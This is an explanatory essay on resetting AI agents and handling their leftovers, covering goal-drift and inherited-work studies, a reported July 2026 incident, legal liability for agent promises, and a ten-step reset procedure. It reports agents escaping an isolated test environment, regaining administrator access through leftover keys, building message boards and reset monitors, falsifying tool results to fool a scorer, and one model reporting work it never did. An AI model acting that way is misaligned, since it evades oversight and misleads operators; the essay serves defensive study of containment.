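Researchers have tested whether agents keep to an assigned goal, and whether they pick up another agent's departure from it. In *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift, Arike and colleagues put agents in charge of a simulated stock portfolio with a goal such as maximising profit, then pressured them towards a competing goal. All the agents drifted to some extent, and they drifted more after a longer phase of pursuing an instrumental goal, which is a means to the main one. Telling them that profit was their "one and only goal" significantly reduced the drift.

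Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used the same simulation with newer models and added a handover between agents. Let S be the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, M the money in stocks that work against it, and B the total budget. Their drift score is

0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M) / B

If the whole budget is invested across the two kinds of stock, the score equals the share in stocks that work against the goal. For example, a fund with 70% of its money in those stocks scores 0.7.

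When they started from scratch, the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. The researchers then gave them the transcript of a run in which an older model, GPT-4o-mini, had drifted for 30 steps, and had them continue for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini-2.5-Flash generally drifted further. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the goal consistently. Most models varied considerably across the ten random seeds used in each experiment.

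Another version of the test is closer to the shop's change of task. The instructions told the agent to minimise emissions until it passed a set threshold, then switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini handled the 32-step emissions phase and the next ten steps before a newer model took over. Most of the newer models recognised that profit was now the goal and invested each quarter's new money accordingly, but they kept the environmental stocks they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 consistently removed all drift within ten steps. A shop agent with the same weakness would rent no new servers but would leave the old ones running.

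Models can also keep pursuing an earlier goal of their own. Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) after 15 steps, changing the goal from maximising profit to minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning mostly did too.

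This evidence concerns transcripts, not infrastructure. Each model had the old run's messages in its context window, where clearing the conversation would have removed them, and nothing in the simulation acted on its own. The results apply most directly to an operator who resumes an old session or hands over a long history. They may also apply to some tasks more than others, since a smaller set of tests in a simulated emergency room suggested that the effect depends heavily on the setting. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently.

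### Experiments with inherited work

*SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that inherit a workspace without a transcript. Earlier agents had attempted programming tasks and declared them finished, although their work failed hidden tests. The researchers saved 198 of the resulting states, from 111 tasks. Some were code repositories, and others were whole machines with installed software and sometimes virtual machines still running. A new agent then received the original request and the inherited state, with no sign of an earlier attempt. For comparison, the same model attempted each task from a clean start.

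| Model | Repository, clean start | Repository, inherited | Machine, clean start | Machine, inherited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 14.3% |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 33.3% | 12.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 38.1% | 14.3% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 71.4% | 36.5% |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 42.9% | 20.6% |

Every model did worse with inherited work, by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points, even though the typical repository already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. Li and colleagues attribute much of the loss to "acceptance bias", in which an agent decides what remains to be done from the existing work without checking that work against the request. In 58.9% to 88.2% of the failed repository runs, the same tests failed at the end as at the start. The agents could have passed most of these tests, since the same models passed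 72.8% to 88.4% of them from a clean start.

The agents looked at the inherited changes in every run, and none discarded them to start again. In failed runs, they kept 86.4% to 98.6% of the lines the earlier agent had written. They often opened files that the earlier agent had wrongly left unchanged, but edited such files in only 6.7% to 15.0% of runs with inherited work, compared with 40.5% to 47.9% of runs from a clean start. In one case, Gemini-3.8-Flash inspected the inherited code, ran the project's own tests, changed nothing and reported, "I have implemented the requested encryption package."

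This is good evidence that a half-finished system can influence what a new agent thinks its task is. However, the old and new agents had the same request, so the experiment shows that agents inherit the scope of earlier work. It did not test whether they would abandon a new aim for an old one. The experiment also used only earlier work that was wrong but looked complete, and inheriting sound work would presumably help. The result for whole machines, which are closest to leftover infrastructure, is based on 33 states from 21 tasks.

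Some systems deliberately pass on earlier work but try to let new agents set their own direction. *AgentGA* (2026) describes one that improves code over several generations of agents. Most new agents start in a fresh workspace with archives of earlier work, which they can read when they choose, and none continues an earlier conversation. The acceptance bias in SWE-Residual is a reason to doubt that agents will always set their own direction.

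### What remained after the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills left their isolated environment and broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The infrastructure the agents left behind is useful evidence because it was real and because OpenAI cleaned up more than once.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the first clean-up was on 5 and 6 July, before the break-in at Hugging Face. Agents had taken control of an internal server that supplies software packages and turned it into a message board. OpenAI took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and stopped giving new runs a shared login. It also deleted the messages, according to the timeline in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). Tests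 resumed on 7 July. On 8 July, agents created a new message board on an internal copy of the same package software.

The agents may have come up with the idea again without a leftover prompting them, since they faced the same kind of test with much the same tools. The model behind them had also trained while agents had an earlier message board, and that training may have taught it to look for one. If so, the influence came through the model's weights, which cleaning up a server does not change.

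The events of 19 July are clearer evidence. In a separate test, agents running a different model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package server's storage, and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI notes that the agents did not need to keep a program running on the server because they could create new administrator credentials as needed. The new agents therefore inherited access from the earlier ones, which fails the second standard for a reset. This does not show that they inherited an aim, because they had their own test to pass.

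The clean-up after the break-in was much larger. Hugging Face had taken the steps in the last row below by 16 July, and OpenAI began its own on 20 July:

| Where | What the agents had left | What the responders did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research systems | Six groups of containers and 22 administrator accounts | Stopped the containers and removed the accounts |
| OpenAI's package server | 311 repositories that served as message boards | Disabled them |
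| OpenAI's compromised machines | Ways back in | Reinstalled the machines; began rebuilding the whole cluster, its database and its storage |
| An account at another organisation | Tools, credentials and saved results | Preserved copies, then began removing the public files |
| Hugging Face's systems | A foothold in several clusters; exposed credentials | Removed the foothold, rebuilt the compromised machines, and revoked and replaced the credentials |

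The last row comes from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which says the company also began replacing other secrets as a precaution. Both companies rebuilt compromised machines, which avoids the need to find every change the agents made to them. Keeping copies also helped, because OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the preserved files. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, it learned that two of them had already been replaced in response to the break-in.

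OpenAI also shut down the model behind most of the activity. By 23 July it had reported that all work with that family of models had stopped, but it later found another version running and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI was searching its own systems for models it had built, and still needed almost a week to find the last one.

### Objections to the two claims

Much infrastructure is neutral. A server runs whatever software someone puts on it, and the new instance could use the shop's extra servers for its own work. The weaker claim therefore applies only to leftovers that contain a rule or purpose, such as the function with its threshold. The type of resource doesn't always show whether a leftover is neutral, because a database may only store old orders or may supply the server count that a scaling rule reads. A neutral leftover can still get in the way of the new aim, since the two servers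 cost money even when idle.

Another objection is that a program can keep performing its function without intending anything, as a thermostat set to 25 degrees last winter keeps heating the room. This objection does not affect the weaker claim, which is only about effects. The shop receives the same bill whether or not any agent still wants the servers. But because a function that is still running is no evidence that any agent now has the old aim, the stronger claim needs experiments on what new instances do.

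Fixed code cannot adapt. If the operator revokes the function's permission to rent servers, it will fail the same way every time and will not look for another hosting company. Most leftovers are like this, so they are far easier to stop than an agent that plans. They can still thwart a new instance that hasn't identified them, because they repeat the same action indefinitely. An agent that can adapt can also make use of fixed material. The key material at OpenAI did nothing until new agents found it.

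The objection fails for a leftover that calls a model, such as an hourly job with the saved prompt "keep the site fast". If the new instance deletes a server, that model can work out why pages are slower. It might move the site to a larger machine, ask a developer to restore the server, or send the new instance reasons to stop deleting servers. The operator has then replaced only one of two agents, and the other still pursues the old aim. Both claims apply to such a job, because it serves the old aim directly and can argue for it to the new instance.

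Good evidence supports the last objection, that clear new instructions may prevail, though it applies only to the stronger claim. Several models in the stock simulation changed goals as soon as the system prompt changed. In OpenAI's tests after the incident, the instructions and harness from its commercial products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI also intends new training to teach its models to distrust instructions that other agents send outside approved channels, according to Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack*.

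Instructions seem to work better when they mention what the agent has inherited. When Menon and colleagues stated explicitly that the budget included stocks the fund already held, GPT-5-mini went from struggling with the goal to following it consistently, though most other models improved slightly or not at all. The shop's operator could therefore ask the new instance to cut hosting costs "including servers and automation from the sale" rather than just to cut costs. A model's general ability to put the operator's instructions first is a less reliable safeguard. Qwen3-235B was among the better models at following the system prompt over a contradictory user message, yet it still picked up drift from the old transcript. An instruction to the new instance also won't affect the function until somebody carries it out.

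### Accidental and deliberate leftovers

A leftover is accidental if it remains only because nobody removed it, and deliberate if the agent left it so that its aim would outlast the run. The shop's function is an accidental leftover, even though the agent built it on purpose, because the agent wanted it to handle busy hours during the sale and had no plans for a later reset.

The difference matters most when the operator asks the old instance for a list of everything it created. Suppose there are ten leftovers and an honest agent has a 10% chance of forgetting each one. On average, its list contains nine of the ten, and it omits the function one time in ten. An agent trying to preserve the function can list the other nine correctly and omit the function, the item that matters most, every time. Both lists look about 90% complete, and both pass if the operator checks that the listed items exist.

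An agent's records can be wrong without any intent to mislead. In the acoustics benchmark, the agent's record of the run that executed the old skill files listed no skill calls. The calls appeared only in the log of the run's actions.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provides some evidence of deliberate behaviour. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It found that agents had prepared automatic signals that would send information to the message board after an agent had submitted its task and stopped running. The agent that started the main board also gave a newcomer with the same task a dossier of its unfinished research, and the newcomer went on to give other agents hundreds of assignments. When a container reset returned an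 agent's memory to an earlier state, the messages it had posted remained, and agents built monitors to report such resets to the board.

These agents knowingly created things that would be useful after a run or a reset. They wanted passing scores on tests, many of which were impossible to pass as intended, and most of the agents that benefited were running at the same time. The evidence therefore shows that agents can leave working devices and instructions for other agents, but not that an agent has hidden infrastructure from its operator so that its replacement would continue its work.

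The same investigation is a reason to be cautious about transcripts, because METR found that agents had falsified tool call results in at least 96 of about 1,300 of them. The cases it found were small tests, and the agents' stated reasoning was about fooling an automated scorer, not people. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully because METR found the false results in transcripts OpenAI had supplied.

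An agent's own inventory is still useful because it may include things that no search would find. The operator can investigate each entry but should not assume the inventory is complete.

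## Commitments made to outside parties

An inventory of what the old instance created should also include what it promised to outside parties. If the agent agreed by email to a month's subscription for a shop, the supplier still has that email and will send an invoice, even if the operator deletes every file and server the agent made. Deleting the shop's copy of the email removes only the shop's own evidence of the terms.

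### Completed effects, open duties and expectations

A payment that has gone through is a completed effect. Nobody owes anything more, but the operator still needs a record so that no one pays twice. An order awaiting delivery is an open duty, because the wholesaler has to deliver the packaging and the shop has to pay for it. An expectation is weaker than a duty. If the agent told a customer that pages would soon load faster and they don't, the customer may be annoyed but probably has no legal claim.

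It is often hard to tell whether an outside party is owed something or only expects it. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a business whose chatbot had no authority to offer discounts but generated a coupon code for 80% off. The customer paid a deposit on a large order and put the code in the comments. The owner refunded the deposit, cancelled the order and explained that the code was not valid. That settled the matter in practice but left open whether the customer could have insisted on the discount.

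### When an agent's promise binds the operator

An agreement can bind a business even if nobody there knew about it. The Minnesota Legislature's *325L.14 Automated Transactions*, the state's version of a uniform act that most US states have adopted, allows two parties' software to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the programs did. A program and a person can also form a contract, as the shop's agent and a supplier's sales clerk could.

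The *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, drafted by the UN's commission on international trade law (UNCITRAL), also covers who is responsible for an automated system's actions. It was the subject of a UN General Assembly resolution in December 2024, but has no force in a country until that country enacts it. Under the model text, the parties can agree on their own procedure for attributing such actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to perform it, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this.

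Under an optional article, the supplier could not rely on an order that the shop could not reasonably have expected if the supplier knew, or should have known, that the shop did not expect it. A month's subscription looks like an ordinary purchase, so the article would probably not help the shop. It might help if the agent had ordered 900 subscriptions for a business with six employees.

The law of agency fits AI agents poorly. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US common law, agency is a relationship between two persons who both consent to it. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) reviews an article by Deborah DeMott, a legal scholar and the Restatement's sole Reporter. DeMott regards an AI agent as a tool of its user and not as anyone's legal agent.

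DeMott thinks the agency-law doctrine of apparent authority could still help outsiders. It makes a business responsible for someone if the business's own words or actions lead outsiders to reasonably believe that person has authority. Mik replies that the doctrine may be redundant, since the user of a tool is already responsible for it. Customers may also see a company and its bot as one party.

Ending someone's actual authority does not by itself end their apparent authority. According to the American Law Institute, apparent authority lasts until the outsider can no longer reasonably believe that the person still has actual authority. If a court applied this rule to AI agents, the shop could be responsible for orders that a leftover program placed after the reset. The operator can easily reduce this risk by telling suppliers that the old agent has stopped.

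Agency law also treats a principal as knowing important facts that its agent knew. If courts extended this to AI, they might treat the shop as knowing a condition that the supplier had mentioned only to the first instance, even after the operator had deleted the transcript. Mik urges caution here, partly because information in a neural network's weights is difficult to extract. That difficulty would not arise for an email the agent had received.

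In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal made the airline pay for its chatbot's mistake, but did not base its decision on contract or agency law. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied within the 90 days, but did not get the refund.

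Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and the customer, Moffatt, had reasonably relied on it. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a statement to a customer, not an order. But it suggests that an operator may have to pay for an agent's words even where they create no contract.

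A Chinese court reached the opposite result on different facts in January 2026, and neither side appealed. A chatbot had invented a university campus, insisted that it existed, and promised the user 100,000 yuan if the answer was wrong. According to Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG, the Hangzhou Internet Court held that the promise did not bind the chatbot's provider, and that providers are liable for inaccurate output only if they are at fault. The news outlet Sixth Tone reports that the promise was also not binding because the developer had not authorised the system to express intent on its behalf.

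Air Canada's chatbot explained the airline's own fares, while the Hangzhou chatbot offered something close to a bet. The shop's position is more like Air Canada's, because the operator gave the agent a business task and a way to write to suppliers. The Hangzhou ruling does not settle what happens when a business has authorised its agent to make deals.

Consumer regulators may take a strict view as well. In KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise*, the director of Utah's Division of Consumer Protection rejects "the chatbot did it" as an excuse for deceptive practices. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides draft standard terms for deals between businesses, but the European Law Institute had not approved them as of the May version. Until the law is clearer,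 an operator should assume that an ordinary order from its agent is binding and get legal advice about an unusual one. A reset is unlikely to be a defence, because under the UNCITRAL text a party generally cannot escape the consequences of breaking a legal rule just because it used an automated system.

### A ledger outside the agent

A complete reset lets the new instance keep only approved information, but someone still has to remember unfulfilled commitments. These requirements conflict only if the agent has to remember the commitments itself. The shop owes the supplier, so the shop can keep the record. The operator can keep a ledger of commitments outside the agent's storage, review the entries, and pass on only those the new instance needs.

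With some invented details, the entry for the subscription could look like this:

| Field | What it records | The shop's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Party | Who expects something, and how to reach them | The supplier's sales contact |
| Promise | What exactly the agent agreed to | One month of page-speed reports for $300 |
| Date due | When someone has to act | Free cancellation until the 12th; starts on the 15th |
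| Authority | Who allowed the agent to agree, and whether that permission still applies | The operator's budget for the sale, which is over |
| Status | Open, completed, cancelled or disputed | Open; unpaid |

The entry leaves out why the agent wanted the reports. Including a reason such as "needed to keep pages under one second" would carry the old aim into the new run along with the duty. A reference to the original email lets the human reviewer check the terms without showing the email to the new instance. It also provides the rollback traceability that Ding and colleagues call for. If the first instance's measurements turned out to be wrong, the operator could find the orders that relied on them.

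The harness can add an entry to the ledger whenever the agent makes a payment or completes an order form. Promises in ordinary prose are harder to detect. "We'll take it from the fifteenth" contains no price or product name, so someone has to read the agent's sent messages, preferably while the transcript still exists. Invoices and the supplier's records can fill some gaps, but the ledger will still miss many expectations, such as a customer's impression that the shop always replies within a minute.

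An out-of-date ledger causes its own problems. Ding and colleagues describe agents that treat a finished or cancelled task as open, or resume an obligation after its conditions have changed. They add that most research on agent memory tests whether an agent remembers a task, not whether it keeps the task's status correct. An agent that cannot spend money or contact anyone would have an empty ledger, so its operator can do without one.

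### Settling each entry

The operator can fulfill a commitment, cancel it, renegotiate it, or keep it open and name someone responsible for it. Suppose the reset takes place on the 10th. Fulfilling the commitment means paying $300 for reports that the shop may no longer need. Cancelling is free if the operator writes to the supplier by the 12th and costs $90 after that. If the shop wants some of the reports, it could ask to buy a single week of them for $100, but the supplier has to agree.

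Keeping the entry open makes sense when the shop wants the service or cannot settle the matter before the next run. The named person must be able to answer the supplier and approve the payment. They also need to watch for renewals, because a $300 subscription that renews monthly costs $3,600 a year.

### Compensating transactions

Cancelling a booking is a compensating transaction, a later step that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced a method built on such steps, which they called the saga, for long-running database work in 1987. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply it to teams of agents. They divide a task into steps T₁ to Tₙ and pair each with a compensating step, C₁ to Cₙ. If step Tⱼ fails, the system runs

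Cⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₂, …, C₁

so it offsets the most recent completed step first. In their travel example, the steps are a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a second hotel and a flight home. If the second hotel falls through, the system cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the flight. With invented cancellation fees of $20, $50 and $150, the traveller would end up with no bookings and $220 less. Compensation therefore restores the original position only approximately, and some steps, such as a message that someone has already read, have no real opposite.

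SagaLLM specifies how to cancel each booking before making it, and keeps confirmation numbers, cancellation policies and deadlines in a log outside the agent. Both measures would help the shop, whose agent made its promise without recording how to withdraw it. But a saga offsets completed steps only when another step fails. The shop's sale succeeded, so nothing would trigger a cancellation, and the operator still has to decide which commitments to offset.

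In March 2025, Chang and Geng compared SagaLLM with four models on four planning problems. In one, friends are travelling to a wedding when an accident at 1:00 pm triples travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1 discarded the record of what had already happened and sent a driver to the airport, although the original plan had that driver arriving there by 12:40. Claude 3.7 noted the accident but did not update the driving time. Chang and Geng credit only SagaLLM with handling the alert correctly, although they also describe GPT-o1's plan as feasible. These are single worked cases without success rates, and the models are old. They illustrate how an agent can plan to repeat a completed step, but they involved no real cancellations, so they are not evidence that compensation works with real suppliers.

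### Restoring a checkpoint

Some operators rewind an agent to a checkpoint, a saved copy of its earlier state, instead of starting a new run. Rewinding restores what the agent knew at the checkpoint but does not undo its later dealings with outside parties.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers $500 to Bob and then crashes because a service Bob controls sends a malformed reply. The harness restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, the agent pays again, and Bob has $1,000. Banks can normally prevent this because each request carries a unique reference, and the bank recognises a repeated one. But the restored model generates a new reference, so the bank treats the second request as a new payment.

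The researchers tested this using Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. All ten restored runs produced a duplicate payment, and none of ten runs without a restore did. They placed the checkpoint just before the payment, so the test does not measure how often restores cause duplicates in ordinary use. They also found reports of related problems in 12 agent frameworks, including repeated emails in CrewAI and repeated charges in n8n. None of the 12 guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

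A restored agent can also reuse an approval that was meant to work only once. In the paper's example, a manager issues a single-use token for deleting one customer's data. After the deletion, an employee rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval and tells it to delete another customer's data. The second deletion succeeded in both trials when the server checked only the token's signature. When the server kept a list of used tokens, it rejected every attempt. Two trials are very few, but the outcome follows from the design, because using a token doesn't change its signature.

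Zheng and colleagues propose logging every irreversible tool call outside the agent. After a restore, a second model would compare each new call with the log. If the agent tried to repeat a payment, the system would return the recorded result without paying again. If the recipient had changed, it would block the call until someone explicitly started a new branch of the task. It would also warn an agent about to reuse a spent token. They have not built this system, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could make mistakes or be fooled by an attacker. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) takes the same general approach with REMIT, a component that intercepts operations inside the agent's runtime.

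A simpler safeguard would be for the harness to take each payment reference from the shop's ledger entry instead of letting the model invent one. The bank could then recognise a repeated request. This would also help after a full reset, when a new instance assigned to pay outstanding invoices might find one that the old instance had already paid.

### When the supplier writes to the new instance

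On the 11th, the supplier emails the address that the shop's agent uses: "Your page-speed reports start on the 15th. Please confirm." The new instance, whose task is to cut hosting costs, knows nothing about them. Without a ledger, each obvious reply causes a problem:

| Reply | Likely result |
|---|---|
| "We have no record of this." | The supplier produces the old email, and the shop may still owe $300 |
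| "Confirmed." | The shop takes the reports although nobody decided to, and a fraudster could get the same answer |
| "Please cancel." | The shop pays nothing, but may lose a service that someone there wanted |
| "Please send the details." | The supplier forwards the whole correspondence |

Asking for details can bring the old task back, even though it looks like the most careful option. The forwarded correspondence might include the first instance's explanation: "We must keep pages under one second whatever the traffic, so we are keeping four servers." The new instance would take this as the shop's own policy, since the message is genuine and concerns a genuine duty. It might then restore servers that it had just removed. The reset would also fail the first standard. However, a few quoted emails may have less influence than the full transcripts in the experiments by Menon and colleagues.

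With a ledger, the harness can route mail from any party with an open entry to the person responsible, here an employee called Dana. Dana finds the entry, cancels a day before the deadline and updates the status. If the shop decides to keep the reports and have the new instance handle them, Dana can give it a short instruction: "The shop has agreed to one month of page-speed reports from this supplier for $300, starting on the 15th. Do not renew. Refer questions to Dana." Dana also has to remove quoted correspondence from any supplier email before forwarding it.

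The mail rule will fail if the supplier writes from a new address or opens a ticket, so the operator can also tell the new instance to send Dana any claim about an earlier promise, without confirming it, denying it or asking for the history.

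## Carrying out a complete reset and checking it

Dana can cancel the page-speed reports because someone recorded the promise before deleting the old instance's notes and transcript. The order of steps matters throughout a complete reset because one step can destroy information that another needs, and a program that is still running can undo steps the operator has already completed.

### Ten steps and the reasons for their order

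1. Block new actions and new credentials. The operator ends the agent's session and adds a rule that prevents its identities from creating keys, accounts or servers. Without the rule, the list of leftovers could go out of date while the operator is still writing it.
2. Preserve evidence. The operator copies the transcript, the logs, the disk and details of the running processes to storage that no agent can read. A process's memory and environment variables disappear when it ends, so the copying has to come before the operator stops anything.
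3. List the state in all six layers. Cloud logs, the issuers' lists of keys, the operating system's process list and the agent's own inventory may each include items that the others lack.
4. Disable triggers, so that they cannot restart the programs the operator is about to stop.
5. Stop processes. A program that loses its access while running may fail halfway through a change to a database, so it is better to stop it before revoking its credentials.
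6. Revoke access, including every credential that the agent made with another one.
7. Tear down infrastructure with the operator's own credentials. The agent's no longer work by now, and a separate login makes the clean-up easy to tell from the agent's actions in the logs.
8. Settle commitments, or record them in the ledger with a person responsible for each.
9. Clear the conversation and stored memory. The operator may need both to make sense of everything else, and they do little harm while no agent reads them.
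10. Start the new instance with a new identity and only the approved carry-over.

The order of some steps is flexible. Dana can write to the supplier as soon as the list exists, and should if a cancellation deadline is close. The operator may also have to go back a few steps. If the operator finds the "monitor" account in the logs only during revocation, they have to block it too and then check what it has created.

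Listing the state probably takes the most time, but an operator can prepare much of the list in advance. Saul (2026), who manages the AWS team that helps customers with security incidents, recommends cataloguing an AI system's execution roles, API keys, service accounts, delegation tokens and the trust relationships between services before anything goes wrong. The shop would need to add schedules and promises to that catalogue.

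### Two orders that leave something behind

Suppose the operator starts by wiping the agent's files and transcript. The watcher program is still in the machine's memory, with a copy of the API key in its environment. The hosting account lists a user called "monitor", which the operator takes for a colleague's tool because the transcript that explained it is gone. The ticket-system token is gone too, so the operator has to look for that grant in the account settings. Unless the operator traces the "monitor" user through the hosting logs, the shop still has an account that can create new keys, even if all the later steps go well. It also has a subscription that nobody has cancelled.

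The reset also fails if the operator starts with whatever costs money and leaves the cloud function until last. In this example, the operator revokes the API key at 2:00 pm, deletes the two servers at 2:05, stops the watcher at 2:10, removes the hourly job at 2:20 and removes the cloud function at 2:25. The function is still active until 2:25, so it replaces both servers by 2:10 and restarts the watcher by 2:15. Every item on the list is ticked, but the shop still has two new servers and a running watcher, although the watcher can no longer reinstall the function without its key. A check that looks only for the old servers' ID numbers would pass, because the new servers have different ones.

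### What to do at once in an emergency

If an agent is breaking into another company's systems or copying customers' data, the operator can't wait for a complete list. The operator should block new actions, disable triggers, stop processes and revoke access at the same time, because any part left working could restore the others. The operator can deal with teardown, commitments and memory later.

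To act quickly without losing evidence, the operator can pause the agent's virtual machine and cut its network connection, which stops its programs but keeps their memory for later study. This doesn't work for a cloud function, where the operator has to rely on the provider's logs.

Someone also has to decide quickly what the business can do without. Saul recommends preparing a decision tree that covers what a team can isolate without breaking production and what doing nothing would cost. The shop can take the agent's machine offline immediately, but the extra servers may be handling customers' orders. Eddy (2026) reports in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, urged tighter access controls and advance authorization. The advice concerns intrusions, but advance authorization is useful for resets too. If the shop has already agreed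 who may pause the function overnight, that person can act without waiting for the owner's approval.

An emergency shutdown covers only what the operator knew about at the time, so the operator still has to carry out the ten steps afterwards at normal speed. The general US guide to incident response, SP 800-61, likewise groups containment, eradication and recovery into one phase, between detection and the review afterwards. According to a talk abstract from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026), every phase of that guide needs rethinking when the attack targets a model or an autonomous agent.

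### The shop's reset, item by item

The shop has no emergency, so its operator can follow the normal order. The new instance will cut hosting costs, and the operator has decided to give it only the two response-time measurements and their source.

| Item | Action | Proof of completion |
|---|---|---|
| Old instance | End its session; stop its identities from creating anything | The hosting account refuses a test request for a new key |
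| Transcript, logs and disk | Copy them to storage only the operator can read | The copies open and match the originals |
| Hourly job | Delete it | Nothing starts at the next full hour |
| Cloud function | Pause it | Its log shows no new runs under test traffic |
| Watcher program | Stop it | It is absent from the process list, also after the next full hour |
| Extra API key | Revoke it at the issuer | A request with the old key fails |
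| "Monitor" account and its SSH key | Delete the account; remove the key from both servers | Both logins fail |
| Agent's hosting login and ticket-system grant | Revoke both | Requests with the old tokens fail |
| Cloud function | Delete it, along with its role | A full list of functions and roles includes neither |
| Two extra servers | Move customers' traffic away, then delete them | The account has no unexplained servers, and charges stop |
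| Disk snapshot and DNS record | Delete both | The account lists no snapshot; the name stops working once cached copies expire |
| Page-speed subscription | Dana cancels it before the 12th | The supplier confirms in writing |
| Conversation, notes, summaries, skill and search index | Replace the agent's disk with a clean one | Its files match the clean image |
| Customer-service agent's copy of the advice | Delete it from that agent's memory | A search there for servers finds nothing from the sale |
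| New instance | Start it with a new identity and the two measurements | The harness's record of its first input contains no other old text |

The function appears twice because the operator has to pause it before stopping the watcher but deletes it only during teardown. Most of the proofs come from a source other than the tool that carried out the action, because a stop command can report success while the process keeps running, as Li and colleagues found with Claude Code.

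### Testing for what the list missed

The table can't prove anything about a leftover that nobody listed. Three further tests can find some of these leftovers.

The simplest check is to try the old credentials. The operator keeps a sealed copy of each one and uses it to make a harmless request that used to work, such as listing the shop's servers. A refusal is evidence of revocation only if the credential once had permission for that request and the request reached the service, since a firewall could cause the same failure. A self-contained token may keep working for up to an hour after revocation, so the operator should repeat the test once the longest token lifetime has passed.

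Watching for resources that reappear takes longer. The operator saves a list of everything in the cloud account and on the agent's machine right after the teardown, then compares it with later lists. Comparing whole lists also reveals replacements with a new name or ID. The operator should wait longer than the longest interval of any known trigger, which in the shop is one hour. Since the function responds to load, a quiet night would be a poor test, so the operator should send the site artificial traffic.

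The broadest test compares the new instance with one started in an environment that no agent has used. Both get the same model, task and approved carry-over, and the operator counts how often each does something the old run might have encouraged, such as renting a server. Every trial needs a new copy of its environment, or leftovers from one trial will affect the next. The unused environment also needs its own cloud account, because in a shared account a leftover function would add servers for both groups and hide the difference.

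Small comparisons settle little. With n trials in each group and observed rates p₁ and p₂, an approximate 95% interval for the true difference is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

Suppose the new instance rents a server in 12 of 100 trials after the reset, and in 5 of 100 in the unused environment. The difference is 7 percentage points, but the interval runs from about −1 to 15. An operator who accepts a difference of up to 3 points could not tell whether the reset had passed. The same rates over 1,000 trials in each environment would give an interval of about 5 to 9 points, and the reset would fail.

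### What 300 clean trials can establish

Often the operator is looking for an effect that should never occur, such as the new instance using the old API key, and sees none. If the effect has probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

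By the statistical rule of three, an effect that doesn't appear in 300 trials probably has a rate below about 1%, because an effect with a rate of exactly 1% would be missed in only 4.9% of such tests. With 30 trials the limit is about 10%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 trials.

A limit of 1% may be too high. If the new instance makes 1,000 decisions a day, an effect at that rate would occur about ten times a day. The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the harness returns a saved answer each time, 300 trials provide no more evidence than one.

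Scheduled jobs break these assumptions. Three hundred five-minute trials, run one after another, take 25 hours. If a leftover job runs once a month, a 25-hour test that starts at a random time has about a 97% chance of missing it, even though the job will run within the month. Adding more trials that day hardly helps, because they all fall in the same part of the month. To apply the rule properly to a monthly event, the operator would need to test over 300 separate months, or 25 years.

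A trigger that waits for a rare event is even harder to catch. If a function responds only to the traffic of an annual sale, monitoring it on ordinary days won't reveal it. Reading the definition of every schedule, webhook and scaling rule is more useful than waiting. The operator can also simulate the event, or set the clock forward in an isolated copy of the agent's machine so that a monthly job starts immediately. Cloud schedules follow the provider's clock, so the operator has to start those jobs manually. These methods won't find a trigger in an account the operator doesn't know about, so it is worth checking the bills and logs even after the new instance has started.

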